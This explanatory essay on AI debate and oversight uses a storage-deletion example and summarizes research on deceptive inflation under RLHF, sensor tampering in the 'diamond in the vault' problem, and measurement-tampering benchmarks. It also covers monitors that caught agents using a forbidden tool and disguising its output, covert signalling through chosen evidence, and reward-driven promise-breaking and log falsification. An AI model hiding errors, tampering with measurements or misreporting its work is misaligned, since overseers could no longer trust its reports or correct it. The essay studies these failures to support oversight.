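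A simple search task shows how a correct answer can carry extra information. A list contains four marked items, three in one half and one in the other, and a program must return any one of them. If the program tries items at random until it finds a marked one, its answer is always correct, but three times in four it comes from the half with more marked items. Someone who sees only the answer gets some evidence about which half that is. A program could also favour one half on purpose to signal an unrelated fact, and its answers would still be correct.

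The paper's theorems concern a slightly different kind of signal. Alice reports a probability for each step of a calculation that involves chance, and Bob can challenge any report that looks wrong. Alice adds a small amount Δ to every report if some hidden fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false.

Bob's challenges hardly affect his opponent's chance of winning when Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is larger for calculations more sensitive to small errors. Over T steps, the information she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the transcript contains a substantial share of what could be learned. The theorems concern slightly inaccurate reports, so they don't directly measure how much a debater could convey by choosing which true records to present.

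A dispute like Heckett and Conitzer's would allow such selection. Under the ranking rule, the right side should submit its highest-ranked set of four records. But it has so many more sets than the wrong side that it could submit any of its top sixteen and still win more than 98% of the time on average. It could therefore pick the set that best served another purpose. For example, an agent that was right about the storage volume might choose records that also made the company's current supplier look unreliable.

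The paper proposes letting Bob challenge either a single report or the average error over the last W reports. Small shifts in the same direction add up, while honest errors tend to cancel out. With this check, an honest Alice whose claim is true still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts every report by 1/(d√W) or more wins less than 1% of the time. Catching shifts as small as 1/(16d) requires W = 256, which gives the judge more to check, and smaller shifts can still go undetected.

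There is no comparable average for a choice among true records. The opponent could flag a suspicious pattern, but it has little reason to if the pattern doesn't affect who wins. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing judges to punish misleading behaviour that an opponent exposes, even if the original question then goes unanswered. This would give the opponent a reason to point out the pattern, but an agent could then lose a debate about a safe deletion because of how it chose its evidence.

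## Hidden errors, altered sensors and claims nobody can check

Limits on what a judge can see also affect how agents learn to behave. Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of attempts at a task, software estimates from their choices what they value, and training pushes the system to score well by that estimate. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when the people see only part of each attempt, such as a log file.

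### Looking good to someone who reads only the log

Lang and colleagues call the true value of an attempt s its return, G(s). The evaluator sees a few observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and estimates the return from that belief. Call the estimate G_obs(s). Ordinary RLHF treats these estimates as the truth, so it trains the agent to maximise G_obs. The evaluator can err in two directions:

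E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), the overestimate

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)), the underestimate

Compared with the best possible agent, an agent shows deceptive inflation if it raises the average overestimate and looks better as a result, and overjustification if it lowers the average underestimate but achieves less. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

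They prove that an agent that looks best without being best must do at least one of these things, provided the same events always produce the same observations. For every attempt, the apparent return equals the true return plus the overestimate minus the underestimate (G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻). So if one agent has a lower true return than another but a higher apparent one, its overestimate must be larger, its underestimate smaller, or both.

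In their main example, an agent has to install a piece of software and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can skip the installation, try it normally, or try it with error messages suppressed. A suppressed failure and a skipped installation both leave an empty log. Suppose a visible failure costs F, hiding the failure costs a further H, and skipping costs nothing. An evaluator who thinks an empty log conceals a failure with probability h will value it at −h(F + H). Hiding the error looks better than showing it whenever

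h < F / (F + H)

If F is three times H, the agent learns to hide errors unless the evaluator is at least 75% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

More suspicion doesn't solve the problem. In one test, the installation worked only one time in ten, so the best choice was to skip it. But the simulated evaluator was 90% sure that an empty log concealed a failure, so the agent learned to attempt the installation anyway, because even a visible failure looked better to the evaluator than an empty log. In a second example, where a successful installation normally leaves no message, the agent learns to print a long log that nobody wants if the evaluator is too suspicious. If the evaluator is too trusting, the agent learns to skip the work because the evaluator takes the empty log as a sign of success.

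In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to answer questions by searching, and rewarded only the outcome. The models also had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. They used it in less than 1% of attempts before training and in more than 99% afterwards. In 5% to 15% of attempts, they also passed off the tool's result as that of an ordinary search.

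Showing the judge the whole record can make hidden errors much easier to detect. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the work of a simulated customer-service agent, such as paying a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish between the two. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 faultless runs. The faults broke a written procedure, which made them unusually clear.

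### Correcting for what the evaluator missed

If the evaluator can't see more, a developer can try to interpret the feedback according to what the evaluator believed. In an early experiment, people watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew that they thought the hand was holding the ball could treat their praise as approval of grasping, not of the hand's actual position.

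Lang and colleagues prove when this works. Let **B** be a table of the evaluator's beliefs, giving the probability of each possible course of events for each possible log. Even with unlimited feedback and a perfect knowledge of **B**, the developer can determine the true returns only up to a constant and anything in

ker **B** ∩ im Γ

The first term, ker **B**, contains every change to the returns that leaves all the evaluator's estimates the same. The second, im Γ, contains every change that some consistent way of rewarding individual situations could produce. If the only change in both sets is zero, the feedback determines what the evaluator values.

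In the first installation example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback reveals only an average value for the two outcomes. A learner could assign a very high value to success with errors suppressed and a low value to success without suppression, and still fit every comparison. In the second example, the feedback does determine the values. Lang and colleagues tested four cases in which ordinary RLHF had failed, and taking the evaluator's beliefs into account produced the best behaviour in three. They attribute one of the three to luck, since the feedback was still ambiguous.

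Without ambiguity, a small mistake about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small mistake about the returns. But beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody assigns probabilities to complete histories of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe a belief as a list of features, such as how firmly the hand seems to hold the ball. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about different observations, taken together, cover every combination of features that can occur. A developer could use a richer list than the evaluator's, as long as it can express the same judgments. Lang and Forré suggest building this list from the internal features of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

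For the installation, a record of the agent's commands would be simpler, because the instruction to suppress errors would be in it.

A gap in the record doesn't prove dishonesty, however. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the original study, proves that an assistant with exactly the same goals as its user may still do best to show the user less. The assistant may choose what to show in order to signal something only it knows. It may hide information to learn the user's preferences from what they choose without it. Or the user may make more mistakes when given more information. The second reason disappears if the user can state the preference. A user who knows the assistant's rule for what to show can still form accurate probabilities, though less certain ones. A judge who finds a gap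 should therefore ask what rule the agent followed.

### The diamond in the vault

Problems are harder to notice when the evidence is present and looks normal than when it is missing, as in the installation example. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people's judgments of the predicted videos guide its choice. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief swap it for a fake, or alter the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. If the actions are too complicated to follow, people comparing the videos can't tell these cases apart.

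The altered camera's video no longer depends on where the diamond is. It is still genuine output from the camera, and a valid signature would prove only that.

Suppose the storage volume has a sensor like this, a dashboard that uses the provider's access log to count how often anyone reads the volume. Two weeks ago, the agent switched off the log to save money, so the dashboard now shows zero reads however many times the nightly job runs. Nobody meant to deceive the judge, but that count is worthless as evidence that the data is unused.

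Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors, but they don't want to depend on them because a sufficiently capable system might find a way around them all. People would then have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. They would rather ask the system what happened. To predict the video correctly, the system must somehow represent that the camera will stop showing the real room. They would train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions using this internal information.

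People can supply correct training answers only for situations they understand, so two very different reporters would give the same answers in training. The "direct translator" reports the information the system has about the diamond. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. They disagree only when the tampering is too sophisticated for people to recognise, which is when an honest answer matters most. If people make mistakes in the training answers, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

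The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper, ran a contest for solutions in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Some proposals tried to rule out any reporter that would help someone predict people's answers. The center's *ELK prize results* explains that a scrambled human simulator could pass this test, because nobody could easily extract the part useful for prediction.

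### Tests for altered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short computer programs. It defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to make a result look good without achieving it. Each program starts with a list containing a diamond, and a "robber" and a "protector" then make changes. Three checks measure the list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, the robber removes the diamond, a hard rock passes the hardness check, and altered code supplies the expected shine and description.

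The researchers trained a language model to predict the three measurements, then tried to use its internal activity to separate real diamonds from faked ones. They had reliable answers only for simple programs without tampering. Four methods beat the basic alternatives on the vault programs. One of them learned from cases where the measurements disagreed, which suggests that someone has tampered with some but not all of them. It also did best on invented stories about AI systems faking profits for an auditor, though it was far from perfect. No method helped much on a more realistic task, finding wrong programs that pass all their tests.

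A related approach is to examine why a measurement looks good. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the "normal reason" that a diamond appears on camera, such as light reflecting from a stable object, and checking whether the same reason explains each new prediction. A perfect fake would look identical but appear for a different reason.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple versions of this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly for one group of named characters and to use a faulty rule for another, then looked for unusual internal activity. On average, their best detector rated a faulty case as more unusual than a normal one 94% of the time with one model and 79% with another (guessing would give 50%). With the second model, detection was close to guessing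 on many tasks outside arithmetic. No detector worked for every model and task, and Johnston and colleagues consider such detectors unready for high-stakes use.

An agent may also fail to mention a change that affects its own processing. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tested 19 models by altering their answers while they were writing them. After the change, the text was less predictable to every model, so the alteration had affected their internal processing, but almost none reported it. When a model did mention something odd, it attributed it to a typing error, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. This shows that information can affect a model without appearing in its reports, although the study didn't test sensors.

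### When both debaters depend on the same sensor

If the agent and its opponent both rely on the dashboard, both will see zero reads, and repeating the query will return the same result. Even an opponent with every reason to object would see nothing to dispute, so its agreement would not be further evidence that the count is correct. Two independent monitors that each miss activity 10% of the time will both miss it only 1% of the time, but two debaters reading the same monitor will still miss it 10% of the time.

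The opponent can still challenge the sensor. It can search the agent log for anything that affected the dashboard and quote the command that switched off the access log. Even without knowing how the sensor failed, it can propose a test with a known answer, in which someone reads one file on the volume. If the count stays at zero, the dashboard isn't working. If the count rises, that would show only that the sensor works now, so the judge would also need evidence about the past two weeks. That evidence might come from something that doesn't depend on the access log, such as charges for data transfer or the records the nightly job should have produced.

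Christiano and colleagues nevertheless believe that debate would not solve the vault problem, even if it overcame every other obstacle. If debate produced assistants that did research and honestly explained their findings, those assistants would learn through steps that people can follow. The system guarding the vault learned by adjusting its internal numbers to fit a huge amount of data, which may be a much more efficient way to discover certain facts. It might exploit an effect in the camera's transistors that neither the judge nor the opponent knows about, and the opponent would then sincerely agree that the diamond was safe.

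This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of any plausible situation in which it fails, so the argument doesn't show that opponents would usually miss tampering. An opponent with the agent log should have a good chance of finding the command that switched off the access log. The chance would be much lower if the agent had switched it off indirectly, through hundreds of settings whose combined effect nobody understood.

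### Ignoring a claim or demanding proof

Sometimes no further test is possible. Suppose the opponent says that last week it saw the nightly job in a supplier's schedule, but it has since lost access and kept no record. The judge can ignore the claim, demand proof, give it less weight, or accept that nobody can answer the question yet.

Ignoring the claim makes sense if a dishonest opponent would say the same thing. Suppose the judge starts at even odds that the job exists, and opponents would make this claim 90% of the time whether it exists or not. The probability after hearing the claim is

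(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 50%

The claim has given the judge no information, so the judge loses nothing by ignoring it. Ignoring it also removes any reward for inventing such claims. But the judge then also ignores an opponent who really saw the schedule, and may not be able to tell that this opponent is less likely than most to lie.

The judge must still consider the original risk. If keeping the volume for another month costs $500 and losing needed data would cost $100,000, deletion has the higher expected cost whenever the chance that someone needs the data is above 0.5%. At 50%, the judge should block the deletion without relying on the opponent's claim.

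Demanding proof gives debaters a reason to look for evidence and keep it. Li and colleagues used this rule to stop their models from using the forbidden tool. A monitor read the full record of each attempt. To accuse the agent, it had to name the suspicious behaviour, quote evidence from the record and explain how the two were connected. Software checked that the quotation was in the record, and another model, the verifier, decided whether it supported the accusation. The monitor gained a point for a proven accusation, scored zero for correctly reporting no problem, and lost a point for an unsupported accusation or a missed deception. A proven accusation also reduced the agent's reward.

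When both the agent and the monitor learned, use of the forbidden tool fell to 0.0% for all three models. Even a smaller monitor could control the largest model. When the monitor didn't learn, the agents still used the tool in 25% to 97% of attempts. The researchers also varied how the verifier worked.

| Verifier | Valid accusations rejected | Unfounded accusations accepted | Attempts using the forbidden tool |
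|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 8.8% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| No check that quotations are in the record | 2.5% | 50.6% | 99.9% |
| No written reasoning before the decision | 87.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The last version never accepted an unfounded accusation, but it rejected so many valid ones that the agent could cheat almost freely. The version without a quotation check accepted unfounded accusations and also failed to stop the cheating, perhaps because an agent that loses reward for honest work too has little reason to stop. Li and colleagues prove that the method works in theory if the verifier's expected score is less than half a point from the correct one in every possible case and the expected penalty outweighs what the agent gains by cheating.

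Even the full version rejected about one in eleven valid accusations, and a version with a smaller verifier rejected about one in four. The misconduct in these accusations had all left traces in the record. If only 30% of true warnings about a storage volume can come with proof, a judge who requires proof will reject the other 70%, however well the verifier works.

The judge can instead put the burden of proof on the agent, since the agent wants to do something irreversible. True warnings then matter less, because the volume stays unless the agent justifies deleting it. But the agent can never prove that nobody needs the data, so a strict judge would never allow a deletion. The company would have to say in advance what evidence is enough, such as a month of access records from a tested log.

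### Giving a claim reduced weight

Between believing a claim and ignoring it, the judge can ask how likely a false version would have been to survive. Keep the even odds and the 90% rates, but suppose that 80% of false claims would be exposed during the debate and true ones never would. For a claim that survives, the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why an unproven claim can deserve some belief. If an opponent could have refuted a false claim, their failure to do so is some evidence that the claim is true. If both debaters depend on the same broken dashboard, the chance of exposing a false claim may be close to zero, and the probability that the claim is true stays at about 50%.

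A dishonest debater will also avoid lies that are easy to expose. The 80% rate might be accurate for false claims in general but much too high for the ones a skilled liar chooses. If the true rate is 20%, the same calculation gives only 56%. The company could estimate the rate by having debaters lie in practice debates, as long as it let them choose which lies to tell.

Many weak claims can also persuade a judge more than they should. If ten claims would each move the judge from 50% to 56% alone, together they would move a judge who treated them as independent to about 90%, even though all ten might come from one faulty reading. Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state their confidence in each weak piece of evidence, so that an opponent can attack it only if the stated confidence is too high. An honest debater could then offer a half-remembered schedule entry without presenting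 it as certain. Irving and colleagues warn, however, that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that the method would need testing.

### Admitting ignorance

A debater can also argue that the available evidence doesn't settle the question. Irving and colleagues would reward this argument only if the debater can defend it, and the opponent can defeat it by showing that an answer is available.

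They illustrate this with a debate, limited to 100 steps, over who would win a long board game. Alice admits that the game would last too long for the debate to settle the question. They then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question; otherwise, Alice's admission was justified.

In the storage dispute, the agent could say that the dashboard doesn't show whether anyone has used the volume in the past two weeks, and quote its own command to switch off the access log as evidence. The opponent could win by producing other records that do show this. Here the agent's admission is easier to check than either side's claim about the nightly job, and it shows the judge what information is missing.

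If nobody shows the coin, either debater could point out that the judge cannot learn how it landed. The judge would then know not to base a decision on the result.

If judges accept these admissions of ignorance too readily, debaters will learn to argue that nothing is certain, and debate will become useless. Irving and colleagues expect people to notice if that happens. They think the opposite mistake would be harder to detect, because if an opponent can't win by pointing out that a confident debater should have admitted ignorance, people may not find out.

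Training can push models towards false confidence. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the rate of explicitly positive claims from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it was negative.

A model's beliefs about its grader can also affect its honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late version of a model during reinforcement learning. The late version broke an explicit promise 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. The early version's rates were 24% and 40%, respectively. The late version's beliefs had a similar effect on its willingness to fabricate reports in a log-falsification test. Instructing judges to reward justified admissions may therefore have little effect unless the debaters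 also come to expect the reward.

An opponent that wanted to block every deletion could still exploit the rule by finding some uncertainty each time. The judge can limit this by asking which observation would settle the question and how long that observation would take. For the storage volume, someone could switch the access log back on, test it by reading a file, and wait a month.
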